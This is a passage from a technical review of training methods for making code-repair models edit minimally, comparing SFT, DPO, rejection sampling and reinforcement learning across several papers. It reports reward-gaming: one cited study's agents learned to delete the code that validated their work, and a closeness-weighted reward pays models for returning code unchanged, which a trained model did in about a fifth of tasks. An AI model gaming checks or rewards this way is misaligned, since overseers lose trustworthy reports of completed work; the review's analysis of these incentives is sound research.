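After SFT, the model repaired 93% of the programs with familiar bugs and made almost no unnecessary changes. On unfamiliar bugs, only 183 of 400 repairs passed, compared with 313 after reinforcement learning. The SFT model's edits on unfamiliar bugs were smaller on average than the reference patches, but that average covers only the repairs that passed.

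Even the reinforcement learning reward, which values small edits highly, ranks SFT last on the unfamiliar test. Counting failures at −0.2, SFT averages −0.059 per program, rejection-sampled fine-tuning −0.049, DPO −0.036 and reinforcement learning −0.005. (Reinforcement learning has an unfair advantage here, having trained on this very reward.)

The SFT model changed fewer tokens than the reference patch in 21.3% of its passing repairs of unfamiliar bugs, compared with 8.5% for all four methods together. The test's design may explain more of this result than the model does. Two of the unfamiliar changes, turning `items.append(x)` into `items.extend([x])` and turning `x is None` into `x == None`, usually do no harm. If a program contains one of these and a real bug, a repair that fixes only the real bug passes with a smaller edit than the reference patch. A model that leaves unfamiliar changes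 in place would make these smaller passing repairs more often than the others.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that SFT overfits to the kinds of bug in its training data. The form of that data probably made this easy, because each target copies the prompt except for a few tokens changed to undo one of 14 known corruptions. A model can do very well on such data by copying the program and checking it for a short list of suspicious patterns. It would then copy any bug that isn't on the list. Counting the unchanged programs among the 217 failures would show whether this happened.

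The loss on LiveCodeBench may have a related cause. If the SFT targets contained only finished code, the model would learn to answer without working through the problem first, which hurts performance on contest problems. This is a guess, but it would explain why a model trained only on repairs became so much worse at writing programs.

### Why DPO comes close on correctness but not on size

DPO repaired 315 of the 400 programs with unfamiliar bugs, two more than reinforcement learning, but its excess was nearly twice as large, at 0.092 compared with 0.050. On familiar bugs, DPO had made the smaller edits, with an excess of 0.021 compared with 0.046 for reinforcement learning. So DPO did teach the model to make small edits, but mostly for the kinds of bug it had trained on.

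The way the pairs were built may explain this. Both answers in a pair pass, so the pairs contain little information about correctness, and the model mostly keeps whatever debugging ability it had. A pair also shows only which answer is smaller, not by how much, and the researchers drew the pairs once, before training. After a while the model would no longer write the rejected answers, and the pairs provide no feedback on what it writes instead. Reinforcement learning keeps scoring the model's current repairs, and the score reflects how large each edit is. The paper doesn't test this explanation, and a comparison with a single DPO run can't rule out others.

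DPO's correctness is also less secure than the main results suggest. The researchers repeated the comparison with exactly one bug per program, in training and in testing, and used programs from BigCodeBench for the test:

| Method | pass@1 | Excess | Added complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.745 | 0.089 | 0.425 |
| SFT | 0.390 | −0.001 | 0.003 |
| Rejection-sampled | 0.758 | 0.061 | 0.263 |
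| DPO | 0.640 | 0.013 | 0.005 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.753 | 0.024 | 0.113 |

Here DPO made the smallest edits of any usable method but repaired 42 fewer programs than the untrained model. A DPO variant from AdaPatcher, an earlier repair system, had a similar weakness on the main unfamiliar test (0.718 with an excess of 0.064), but did better when the researchers trained only a small set of added weights.

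This table also includes the untrained baseline, which the main table lacks. The model trained with reinforcement learning repaired only three more programs than the untrained model, but its excess was almost three quarters lower. Training made the model's edits smaller without making it noticeably better at debugging.

### The same number of samples

Reinforcement learning drew 16 repairs per program, while the two methods that use candidates had eight. To see whether the extra samples explained its lead, Zhu and colleagues reran it with fewer:

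| Repairs per program | pass@1 | Excess | Added complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.755 | 0.046 | 0.166 |
| 8 | 0.763 | 0.030 | 0.115 |
| 16 | 0.782 | 0.050 | 0.185 |

With eight, the pass rate is slightly lower than with DPO or rejection-sampled fine-tuning, but the excess is less than a third as large. The researchers call this a better trade-off, and most code reviewers would agree.

The budgets still aren't really equal. The other two methods choose from eight candidates once and then train on the chosen ones three times, while reinforcement learning draws new repairs whenever it returns to a program. The check shows that group size isn't decisive, but the total amount of data might still be.

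Eight samples produced smaller edits than both four and 16, for no obvious reason, so differences of about 0.02 in excess between single runs are probably noise.

### Which parts of the reward matter

The researchers trained the model with four versions of the reward and tested it on unfamiliar bugs:

| Reward | pass@1 | Excess | Added complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 0.735 | 0.189 | 0.677 |
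| Edit size only | 0.775 | 0.070 | 0.284 |
| Edit size and complexity | 0.770 | 0.151 | 0.769 |
| Full reward | 0.782 | 0.050 | 0.185 |

The model trained on edit size alone still repaired 310 of 400 programs, three fewer than the model trained on the full reward. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to how they built the data. They made every faulty program by planting a few changes in a correct program, so the smallest repair is also the correct repair, and rewarding the model for getting close to it also rewards correctness. For bugs in real projects, the smallest repair isn't guaranteed to be correct.

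This can't be the whole explanation. If the reward were only the negative of the excess, the unchanged program would score best, because its excess is slightly negative, and a model trained on that reward should have stopped fixing bugs. Measuring the distance from the reference patch instead would hardly help, since the unchanged `count_passes` is only one token away from the correct version. Most likely, failed repairs kept their −0.2 and only the 0.1 bonus for passing was removed. In that case the "edit only" reward still depended on the tests, and its break-even point was 0.2. The paper doesn't give the formula, so anyone who copies the idea should keep the penalty for failing.

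When the reward favored low complexity, the model's repairs were more complex than with the tests-only reward, and their excess was three times that of the full reward. The researchers think the measure is too coarse for local repairs. Few small repairs add or remove a branch or loop, so nearly all of them get the same score. Renaming every variable in a function doesn't change the score, and a rewrite can even improve it, for example by replacing a loop and its nested condition with one library call. This explains why the measure gives little guidance about edit size, but not why complexity went up. Each reward had only one run, so the increase may be partly due to chance.

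### Training a small set of added weights

The runs so far changed all of the model's weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves them frozen and trains a small correction to some of the weight matrices. If *W* is such a matrix, with *m* rows and *n* columns, the model uses

$$W + BA$$

where *B* has *m* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *n* columns. The number *r* is the rank. Training adjusts only *B* and *A*, which together hold *r*(*m* + *n*) numbers. For a matrix with 2,500 rows and 2,500 columns, that is 5,000 numbers at rank 1 and 320,000 at rank 64, compared with 6.25 million in *W*.

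| Rank | pass@1 | Excess | Added complexity | LiveCodeBench change, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.738 | 0.166 | 0.676 | −2.2 |
| 8 | 0.775 | 0.112 | 0.426 | −2.2 |
| 16 | 0.805 | 0.087 | 0.328 | −0.5 |
| 32 | 0.795 | 0.065 | 0.235 | −1.1 |
| 64 | 0.797 | 0.051 | 0.160 | +0.1 |
| All weights | 0.782 | 0.050 | 0.185 | +0.6 |

A rank-64 adapter does as well as training all the weights, and Zhu and colleagues conclude from this that making small edits is a stylistic preference and not a new coding skill. The single-bug results support that conclusion, since the edits shrank while the pass rate did not change. The comparison across ranks supports it less well. A simple preference should fit into a very small adapter, yet excess editing kept falling from rank 1 to rank 64, even after the pass rate had stopped improving. Finding the one token to change in an unfamiliar program may take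 more than a preference for small edits.

A team could store an adapter separately from the base model, use it for repairs, and switch it off for other work.

### Real bugs in Java

The results so far are for bugs planted in Python code. The researchers also tested the models on Defects4J, a collection of bugs that people made in real Java projects, using only the bugs whose fix changes a single method.

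| Model | Pass rate | Tokens edited | Excess | Added complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, untrained | 7.4% | 51.9 | 0.114 | 0.123 |
| 4B, reinforcement learning | 7.0% | 35.3 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| 14B, untrained | 14.9% | 40.3 | 0.105 | 0.149 |
| 14B, reinforcement learning | 14.5% | 34.5 | 0.074 | 0.120 |

The edits shrank in a language that the repair training didn't include, much as PRepair's small edits carried over from Python to Verilog. Excess editing fell by almost half for the 4B model and by 30% for the 14B model, and the pass rates barely changed.

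However, these models fail on at least 85% of the bugs, so the sizes cover only repairs of the easiest few, which may not be the same bugs before and after training. The planted bugs could also be fixed by changing only a few tokens, so the model could rely on small edits being enough. The Defects4J results can't show how this affects bugs that need a larger fix, because the models hardly ever fix those.

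### Is it reinforcement learning that generalizes?

Zhu and colleagues present their results as an instance of a wider pattern. They cite *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), which found that models trained with reinforcement learning could handle changed rules and unfamiliar images in tasks such as visual navigation, while models trained with supervised fine-tuning mostly couldn't.

The researchers' own results don't fit the slogan very well. Rejection-sampled fine-tuning is also supervised fine-tuning, and they ran it for the same three passes and at the same learning rate (which sets how far each update moves the weights) as SFT. The resulting model repaired 78.2% of the programs with familiar bugs and 78.0% of those with unfamiliar ones. The two methods differ in their target answers, so those answers must have caused SFT's collapse, not supervised fine-tuning as such.

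Later work on mathematics also suggests that training data helps explain the difference between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve tasks from other areas. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised fine-tuning with one correct answer per problem did worse, which fits the slogan. But reinforcement learning had used eight answers per problem. Supervised fine-tuning came close to reinforcement learning when the researchers gave it as many correct answers as reinforcement learning had seen, about 39,000. It did equally well when they added the incorrect answers, for about 138,000 in all, and better when they used a suitable mix of answers from two models.

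This is a serious objection to the usual comparisons, with two qualifications. The best mix took 90% of its answers from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning, so supervised fine-tuning relied on reinforcement learning to match it. The test scores also seem to depend on more than reasoning. One of the fine-tuned models scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing would give roughly 10%. Bad reasoning wouldn't put a model that far below chance, and it was more likely giving its answers in a form that the scoring software couldn't parse.

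*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) likewise reports that plain supervised fine-tuning on suitable data can match or beat reinforcement learning. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists results favoring each method, including one in which varied prompts alone were enough to put supervised fine-tuning ahead.

In the repair experiment, SFT used only one answer for each of 4,141 programs and covered only 14 kinds of bug. More answers per program wouldn't help much, because a planted bug usually has only one minimal fix, but more kinds of bug might. Nobody has tried SFT on minimal fixes for, say, 100 kinds of bug, so its score of 0.458 may not hold for more varied training data.

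### Keeping old abilities

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that many comparisons of the two methods measure whether a model keeps its old abilities, not whether it acquires new ones that generalize. In the repair experiment, LiveCodeBench tests whether the model keeps old abilities, and the unfamiliar bugs test whether new ones generalize. The case for reinforcement learning is much stronger for keeping old abilities than for acquiring new ones that generalize.

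Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, fine-tuned models on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. At equal performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved the old abilities better. They found that forgetting depends on how far the model's answers to the new task have moved from those of the original model. They measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

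$$\text{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y) \log \frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the original model gives answer *y*, and $\pi(y)$ is the probability after training. It is 0 when the two models agree completely.

Shenfeld and colleagues studied this in a small network, using a task in which any even digit is a correct label for a picture of an even digit, and likewise for odd digits. Code repair is similar in that many different programs pass the tests. Supervised fine-tuning trained the network towards one arbitrary set of correct labels, while reinforcement learning let it use the correct labels it already favoured. Forgetting under both methods followed the same curve when plotted against the divergence, which explained 96% of the variation (71% in the language models). When they worked out the correct labels closest to the network's existing predictions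 and used those for supervised fine-tuning, the network forgot less than with reinforcement learning.

On this account, reinforcement learning preserves abilities only because it trains on the model's own answers and so tends to stay close to them. The performance losses on LiveCodeBench fit this explanation reasonably well. They are largest for SFT, whose targets come from outside the model, smaller for the two methods that select among sampled candidates, and absent for reinforcement learning.

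Rejection-sampled fine-tuning still lost 6.9 points, even though it trained the model on its own answers. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) report a similar result in *Retaining by Doing*. They fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on correct answers that each model had written before training, which is rejection-sampled fine-tuning without the ranking by size. This caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning did at a similar gain on the new task. Drawing new answers at the start of each pass over the data reduced the forgetting substantially. The model changes as it trains, so the answers it wrote before training gradually become less like the ones it would write now.

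Nobody seems to have tried this intermediate method for small edits. It would run rejection-sampled fine-tuning as before, but with new candidates for each of the three passes. It should take less compute than reinforcement learning, and it would show how much of reinforcement learning's advantage comes from new candidates and how much from the graded reward and the failed repairs.

The learning rate also complicates the comparison, because Zhu and colleagues set it ten times higher for the other three methods than for reinforcement learning. They say they lacked the resources to search the settings thoroughly. Chen and colleagues found that a lower rate reduces forgetting in supervised fine-tuning, but the model then learned less of the new task, even with more passes over the data. Some of the 14.9 points that supervised fine-tuning lost may therefore be due to its settings. *Scalpel vs.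 Hammer*, by Rajani, Gema and colleagues, used similar settings for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, on the same mathematics problems. Supervised fine-tuning still changed the weights more and damaged other abilities more, but it also improved performance on those problems more.

For repairs in larger projects, reinforcement learning may not generalize either. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Code Repair* (2025) describes agents trained with SFT and then GRPO. GRPO added 7 to 20 percentage points in the simplified training setup, but neither the SFT gains nor the GRPO gains transferred to a different setup. In longer runs, some agents learned to remove the code that validated their work. A penalty on edit size would do little to stop that, since deleting a check can be a very small edit.

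## CROCODIL: multiplying test success by closeness to the original code

The repair training described so far used planted bugs. Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *CROCODIL*, used changes that developers had made to real projects in the programming language Rust. They also found that most of the models they tested edit another model's code more heavily than their own. They then trained a small model with a reward that multiplies a score for working code by a score for closeness to the original.

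The trained model made much smaller edits and completed slightly more tasks. It also returned one function in five unchanged, although every task required a change, and the reward probably encouraged that.

### Five versions of each function

To compare how models treat their own code and each other's, Zhong and colleagues needed several versions of the same function, each written by a different model. They started from 4,514 pull requests (changes that a developer submits for review) in 356 Rust projects. They split each pull request into the functions it changes and kept functions of 20 to 200 lines. They found tests that run 2,458 of the resulting 8,235 functions.

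Five models then wrote their own versions of these functions as they stood before the pull request: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and four open-weight models, which anyone can download (Qwen3.5 35B, GPT-OSS 20B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3.1 32B). Each model worked from a description of the function and the code around it, without seeing the developer's version. If a draft failed its tests, the model had up to six rounds to repair it (two for Haiku). In each round, one copy of the model compared the draft with the developer's version and explained the error. A second copy saw only the explanation and rewrote the code, so it was unlikely to pick up the developer's style.

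The researchers discarded versions that overlapped with the developer's code by more than half, because the model might have memorized them. They also discarded versions that already passed the tests for the requested change. This left 603 tasks with code by Qwen3.5, 518 by Haiku, 456 by GPT-OSS, 225 by Olmo3.1 32B and 79 by Olmo3 7B.

Every model then edited every version, including its own, to make the change from the pull request, and wrote out the whole edited function. The researchers standardized the formatting and removed comments, then measured the character edit distance from the original.

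### Smaller edits to a model's own code

Some changes take a few characters and others take hundreds, so the researchers rescaled the distances within each task. If *d* is one editor's distance, and $d_{\min}$ and $d_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest among the five editors, the score is

$$\frac{d - d_{\min}}{d_{\max} - d_{\min}}$$

If the five editors change 40, 60, 80, 100 and 240 characters, they score 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.

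| Editor | Score on its own code | Scores on other models' code | Other models whose code it edited more | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | 0.24 | 0.27 to 0.38 | 4 of 4 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.30 | 0.32 to 0.39 | 4 of 4 | 2 |
| Olmo3.1 32B | 0.25 | 0.27 to 0.32 | 4 of 4 | 3 |
| Olmo3 7B | 0.60 | 0.54 to 0.66 | 2 of 4 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.32 | 0.27 to 0.33 | 1 of 4 | 0 |

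The open-weight models made smaller edits to their own code in 14 of 16 comparisons, and seven of the differences were statistically significant (p below 0.05). Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 16, so the preference is probably real for at least three of the models. Haiku shows no such preference. The paper reports a gap of up to 14%, which is the 0.14 difference between Qwen3.5's scores of 0.24 and 0.38 on the rescaled measure, not a 14% reduction in the number of characters changed.

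The rescaling could account for part of the gap. If the largest edit in the example grew from 240 to 540 characters, the other four scores would drop to 0, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12, even though those edits hadn't changed. Olmo3 7B edits far more than the other models, and its scores are highest on code by Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS (0.64 and 0.66). Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS also score lowest as editors on those two sets. They may therefore seem to edit their own code lightly partly because Olmo3 7B rewrites it heavily.

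This can't explain the result for Olmo3.1 32B, which scores lower on its own code than on either of those two sets, so that result is the best evidence that the effect is real. Another weakness of all the comparisons is that the models succeeded in writing different functions, so a model's own code and other models' code don't cover the same tasks. Distances in characters for the same functions would be more convincing, but the paper gives distances in characters only for Olmo3 7B. That model changed an average of 291 characters in its own code and 414 in GPT-OSS's, but the few functions it managed to write were probably simpler.

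### Does a model recognize its own code?

Current models seem to be poor at recognizing their own work, though a model that did recognize it might trust it more. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) showed five commercial models, including Haiku 4.5, one solution at a time and asked whether they had written it. The models' accuracy was between 49% and 58%, with their own and other models' solutions weighted equally, so guessing would give 50%. Given two solutions, most models tended to claim the longer one.

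A model could still copy familiar code more faithfully without knowing who wrote it. It writes the edited function token by token, and code in its own style consists mostly of tokens it would have chosen anyway. When the code uses another model's names and idioms, it has more chances to substitute its own. In one of Zhong and colleagues' examples, Olmo3 7B renamed a variable in Qwen3.5's code from `tmp_dir` to `td`, a change unrelated to the task. This explanation is plausible but untested.

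Research on how models treat their own work is mixed. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that most models are less likely to correct an error in their own output than the same error from an outside source. But *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) found that models accepted verified corrections to their own drafts about as readily as a fresh model did. Neither result concerns the size of code edits.

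### The reward

To reduce the size of edits, Zhong and colleagues trained Olmo3 7B, the heaviest editor of the five, with GRPO. The reward for an edit is

$$R = \frac{1}{1 + 0.33\,D_m/D_h} \times \left(0.2\,b + 0.4\,p_{\text{old}} + 0.4\,p_{\text{new}}\right)$$

The first factor measures closeness to the original code. $D_m$ is (characters changed + 1) × (lines changed + 1) for the model's edit, and $D_h$ is the same product for the developer's edit. A model edit the same size as the developer's gets 1/1.33 ≈ 0.75, and larger edits get less.

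The second factor measures whether the code works. *b* is 1 if the code builds, meaning the Rust compiler accepts it, and 0 otherwise. $p_{\text{old}}$ is the share of previously passing tests that still pass, so it falls if the edit breaks something. $p_{\text{new}}$ is the share of previously failing tests that now pass, which shows how much of the requested change the model has made.

The formula for closeness comes from Li and colleagues, who used it to shorten models' answers. They multiply rather than add because a model could raise a summed reward just by being brief. In their experiments, adding a length term made answers collapse in length and quality at every strength they tried, while multiplying did not. The same reasoning applies to edits. Unchanged code that doesn't build gets 0 when the two factors are multiplied, but would get nearly 1 point if they were added, almost as much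 as a correct but very long edit.

PRepair avoids this problem by penalizing edit size only in repairs that pass all their tests. That rule needs a clear pass or fail. Multiplying test success by closeness also works when code passes only some tests, and edit size affects the reward more as test success rises.

### Why the developer's edit sets the scale

Li and colleagues compare each answer's length with the average length in its group. Zhong and colleagues instead compare each edit with the developer's edit, because some tasks need more code than others. For example, a 200-character edit is too large for renaming a variable but modest for adding a feature.

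The developer's edit is only a rough guide here, because the developer changed a different version of the function. The same feature might take 3 lines in the developer's code and 10 in Qwen3.5's. For planted bugs, by contrast, Zhu and colleagues could use a reference patch for the exact code the model had to repair.

If every attempt in a group passes all its tests, the two scales rank the attempts identically, from smallest edit to largest. The choice of scale matters more when the group also contains failures or unchanged code. Suppose seven of eight attempts are correct edits with a *D* ten times the developer's, and the eighth returns the code unchanged, which still builds and passes the old tests. Scaling by the developer's edit gives each correct edit 0.23 and the unchanged code 0.60. Scaling by the group's average would raise each correct edit to 0.73 and leave the unchanged code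 at 0.60.

The penalty coefficient, 0.33, also comes from the work on answer length. Li and colleagues chose it after checking, early in training, that a top-scoring answer of average length would still score at least as high as the group's average. With a coefficient of 1.0, answers became much shorter but performance improved little. Zhong and colleagues adopted the same value of 0.33 but report no similar check for edits. Edit sizes can vary much more than answer lengths, especially when characters are multiplied by lines, so the same coefficient can produce a much harsher penalty.

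### What the model earns by doing nothing

Unchanged code can earn a large part of the reward. If it builds, it gets 0.2 for building and 0.4 for the old tests, and its closeness is almost 1, for a total of about 0.6. A fully correct edit of the developer's size gets 0.75. The paper doesn't work through this comparison, but it follows from the published formula. Here are some possible outputs for a task in which the developer changed 60 characters on 3 lines, so that $D_h$ = 61 × 4 = 244:

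| Output | Characters, lines changed | Closeness | Working code | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, developer's size | 60, 3 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Correct, slightly larger | 100, 4 | 0.59 | 1.0 | 0.59 |
| Correct, very large | 400, 16 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Builds and passes the old tests, fails the new ones | 60, 3 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| Unchanged, builds | 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
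| Unchanged, doesn't build | 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

A correct edit scores below unchanged code that builds when

$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.33\,D_m/D_h} < 0.6, \quad \text{that is, when } D_m > 2.02\,D_h$$

*D* multiplies characters by lines, so increasing each by about 40% doubles it. The second output in the table is a good edit, but it gets a slightly lower reward than doing nothing. The fourth is a reasonable attempt that breaks nothing, but its reward is even lower.

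The incentive to leave the code unchanged is stronger for a model that often fails. Suppose each attempt is either correct and the same size as the developer's edit, or doesn't build. If the unchanged code would build, attempting the task has a higher expected reward than leaving the code alone only when the chance of success is above 0.6/0.75 = 80%. Olmo3 7B completed about 16% of the tasks before training.

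GRPO can magnify the difference. In a group with one unchanged function that builds (reward 0.60), one correct but very large edit (0.10) and six failed builds (0), the advantages are about +2.6, +0.05 and −0.44. Training then strongly reinforces leaving the function unchanged and barely reinforces the only answer that completes the task.

Unchanged code earns a reward because the test factor gives partial credit. A factor of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise would give unchanged code nothing, but a model that succeeds on one task in six would then have many groups without a single success, and it would learn nothing from them. Putting more weight on the new tests would be a compromise. With weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, unchanged code would get at most 0.2, and a correct edit would score higher until $D_m$ reached about 12 times $D_h$. However, the model would also lose less reward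 for breaking old behavior. The paper doesn't compare different weights.

### How often the trained model did nothing

After training, 375 of the model's 1,881 outputs (19.94%) left the function unchanged. All of these are failures, because the researchers had removed the tasks that needed no edit. The researchers think the model learned to leave code alone when it didn't know how to make the change. The results partly support this. On the Qwen3.5 tasks where the trained model left the function unchanged, the untrained model had passed an average of 12% of the tests, compared with 23% on the other tasks.

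However, unchanged code often earned 0 instead of 0.6 because it didn't build. The published build rates imply that only 120 of the 375 unchanged outputs (32%) built. The others probably failed because the rest of the pull request had already changed something the function relied on, such as the name of a type. Even so, unchanged code was slightly more likely to build than the untrained model's edits, which built in 25% of the same tasks.

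The formula therefore shows an incentive but doesn't prove that the incentive caused the unchanged outputs. The paper doesn't report how often the model returned code unchanged before training, so the size of any increase is unknown.

### Edit size and success before and after training

The training set had only 355 tasks, from projects that didn't appear in the test. Qwen3.5 wrote all the code to be edited. The researchers trained a rank-32 LoRA adapter, with eight attempts per task and three passes over the data.

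The table shows the results for Olmo3 7B before and after training. The sizes are again rescaled within each task, this time with seven editors, so they can't be compared with the scores above.

| Author of the code | Passes all tests | Edit size, all tasks | Edit size, tasks that both versions pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | 16.9% → 19.1% | 0.54 → 0.20 | 0.31 → 0.22 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 16.2% → 18.4% | 0.54 → 0.22 | 0.35 → 0.22 |
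| Olmo3.1 32B | 20.0% → 25.3% | 0.51 → 0.24 | 0.24 → 0.14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.4% → 20.8% | 0.45 → 0.15 | 0.34 → 0.25 |
| Olmo3 7B | 24.1% → 20.3% | 0.47 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.02 (ten or fewer tasks) |

After training only on Qwen3.5's code, Olmo3 7B made smaller edits to code by all five authors. It also made smaller edits to its own code, so it seems to have learned to edit less in general, rather than specifically to preserve code written by others.

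Across all five sets, the share of tasks completed rose from about 16% to 20%, and the share that built successfully rose from 32% to 41%. Success fell only on the model's own code, by three tasks out of 79, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest switching the adapter off for such code, but the evidence for doing so is weak.

These success rates are low because Olmo3 7B is a weak editor. The other four models passed between 28% and 72% of the tasks, depending on the editor and the author. A team would be unlikely to use a model that fails four tasks in five, however small its edits are, so the results mainly show how the reward affects the way a model edits.

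### Smaller gains among successful edits

The paper says that training roughly halves the size of the edits. This is true over all tasks, but most of those edits fail. Among tasks that both versions pass, the reduction in characters is much smaller:

| Author of the code | Characters changed, all tasks | Characters changed, tasks that both versions pass |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | 413 → 233 | 93 → 74 |
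| GPT-OSS 20B | 414 → 201 | 157 → 106 |
| Olmo3.1 32B | 376 → 221 | 94 → 96 |

Successful edits became 20% smaller for Qwen3.5's code, 33% smaller for GPT-OSS's, and 2% larger for Olmo3.1 32B's. The rescaled score for Olmo's code still improved, probably because it gives each task equal weight, whereas a few long edits can dominate an average in characters. Successful edits in these three groups shrank by at most about a line and a half each, a modest gain for a reviewer.

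The unchanged outputs also lower the averages over all tasks. Without them, the trained model's average for Qwen3.5's code would be roughly 275 characters instead of 233, still a third below the untrained model's.

It is also unclear how much of the reduction comes from the size penalty, because the researchers didn't train a version on the working-code score alone. Teaching the model to write code that builds could also shrink its edits, since some of its largest failures contain invented code. In one task, the model only had to add a case for a new type of processor. The untrained version also invented a definition that the compiler rejected, while the trained version added only the case. In Zhan and colleagues' experiments, a tests-only reward also reduced how many lines small models edited.

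### A strict prompt did not help

The researchers also gave the untrained model a prompt with ten guidelines, such as keeping the existing names, control flow and error handling, and undoing any change the task didn't require.

Across all tasks, the strict prompt made edits slightly smaller for code written by three of the models and larger for code written by Haiku and Olmo3 7B. On tasks that the model passed both with and without the strict prompt, edits were smaller only for Olmo3.1 32B's code. The overall success rate stayed at about 16%, but it rose seven points on Haiku's code and fell five points on Qwen3.5's code and 11 points on Olmo3 7B's own code.

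Zhong and colleagues conclude that prompting can't do what their training does. That seems right for Olmo3 7B, but they tried the strict prompt only on this model, the one that edits most, and a small model may struggle to follow ten rules at once. Zhu and colleagues found that a one-clause request to preserve the code reduced excess edits in most models. The strict prompt's failure on Olmo3 7B is therefore weak evidence about more capable models, and it doesn't show that prompting can't close the gap between a model's own code and foreign code.

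### Under-editing after training

The researchers also looked at tasks that the untrained model completed but the trained one failed. They found that the trained model had become more likely to leave out a requested change that looked minor, especially when a new name had to be carried through a function.

One pull request renamed an error type from `LexError` to `Reject`. The untrained model replaced the name everywhere it appeared in the function. The trained model kept the old name and changed an unrelated list of characters, which broke the code. The paper gives no count of such failures.

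The reward may not have favored this mistake directly, since a function that still uses the old name doesn't build and scores 0 if that name no longer exists in the rest of the project. More likely, the model learned to be cautious on tasks where unchanged code does build, then applied that caution to renames.

Leaving code unchanged is sometimes correct. Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a model that suggests a programmer's next edit but may also suggest no edit. Its test set includes examples of suggestions the model should avoid, so the model can get credit for correctly making no edit. Zhong and colleagues' training set had no tasks whose correct answer was to change nothing. Adding some, as Zhan and colleagues did, might help, provided that unchanged code received a much lower reward on tasks that need an edit.

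Instructions can cause under-editing too. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 200 tasks that needed no change and found that they tended to change the code anyway. Telling the agents to reproduce the reported problem first reduced the unnecessary patches. But when a problem was only partly fixed, the same instruction led agents to leave the rest unfixed.

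## SWE-RL and GAPO: rewarding resemblance to the developer's change

CROCODIL's reward uses the size of the developer's edit as a scale and tests to check whether the code works. Other rewards use no tests and instead score how closely the model's change matches the developer's. An edit much larger than the developer's can't match it closely, so it earns less reward even without an explicit size penalty. That should discourage over-editing, but this is an inference from the formulas, because the main papers on this approach don't report how large their models' edits were.

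### Training on pull requests

Training on real projects is often limited by a shortage of tests. Zhong and colleagues found tests for fewer than a third of the functions they collected. In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by scoring the model's changes only against the developer's patch. The researchers, most of them at Meta, copied 4.6 million projects from GitHub and assembled 24 million merged pull requests. About 11 million remained after they removed automated and otherwise unsuitable ones. They excluded every project in SWE-bench.

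SWE-RL used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on selected pull requests that fixed a bug described in a linked issue. The model read the issue and the full text of the relevant files, reasoned in writing, and wrote each edit as a passage to find and its replacement. GRPO compared 16 attempts per issue.

In early experiments, the prompt contained only the files the developer had changed, and models learned to edit every file they saw. The researchers therefore added related files the developer had left unchanged. The training data had caused the over-editing, much as it caused the needless repairs Zhan and colleagues saw when every training program had a bug.

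### Scoring the similarity of two patches

A response in the wrong format gets −1. Any other response gets a similarity score between 0 and 1 from `SequenceMatcher`, a standard Python tool. It finds the longest passage that two texts share, then repeats the search to the left and right of that passage. The score is

$$\frac{2M}{T}$$

where *M* is the number of characters in the shared passages and *T* is the total number of characters in both texts.

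Suppose the developer fixed `count_passes` by changing `>` to `>=`. The removed line and the added line come to 48 characters, counting indentation and the line break. Here is how some other patches compare, leaving out the unchanged lines that usually surround a change:

| Model's patch | Characters | Characters shared | Similarity | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes `>` to `>=` | 48 | 48 | 1.00 | pass |
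| Changes `>` to `<` | 47 | 46 | 0.97 | fail |
| Writes `if not s < cutoff:` | 51 | 46 | 0.93 | pass |
| Deletes the `if` line | 23 | 23 | 0.65 | fail |
| Rewrites the body | 170 | 46 | 0.42 | pass |
| Changes nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | fail |

The rewrite contains nearly all of the developer's patch, in scattered pieces, so it scores low because of its length. A patch that includes the developer's whole patch and is *k* times as long scores 2/(1 + *k*), which is 0.67 for twice the length and 0.33 for five times. A patch with only half of the developer's text also scores 0.67, so the reward also discourages editing too little. Unchanged code earns no reward, whereas CROCODIL's reward can give it 0.6.

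The table also shows the main weakness of the approach. The patch with the wrong operator scores higher than a correct fix with different wording, and more than twice as high as the working rewrite. If these six patches formed a GRPO group, their average score would be 0.66, so training would reinforce the wrong operator and discourage the rewrite.

### Partial credit or exact match

Wei and colleagues also trained the model with an all-or-nothing reward, which gave 1 for an exact copy of the developer's patch and 0 for any other patch in the right format. They tested each version of the model on SWE-bench Verified with one patch per issue, and told it which files to change.

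| Training | Correct format | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|
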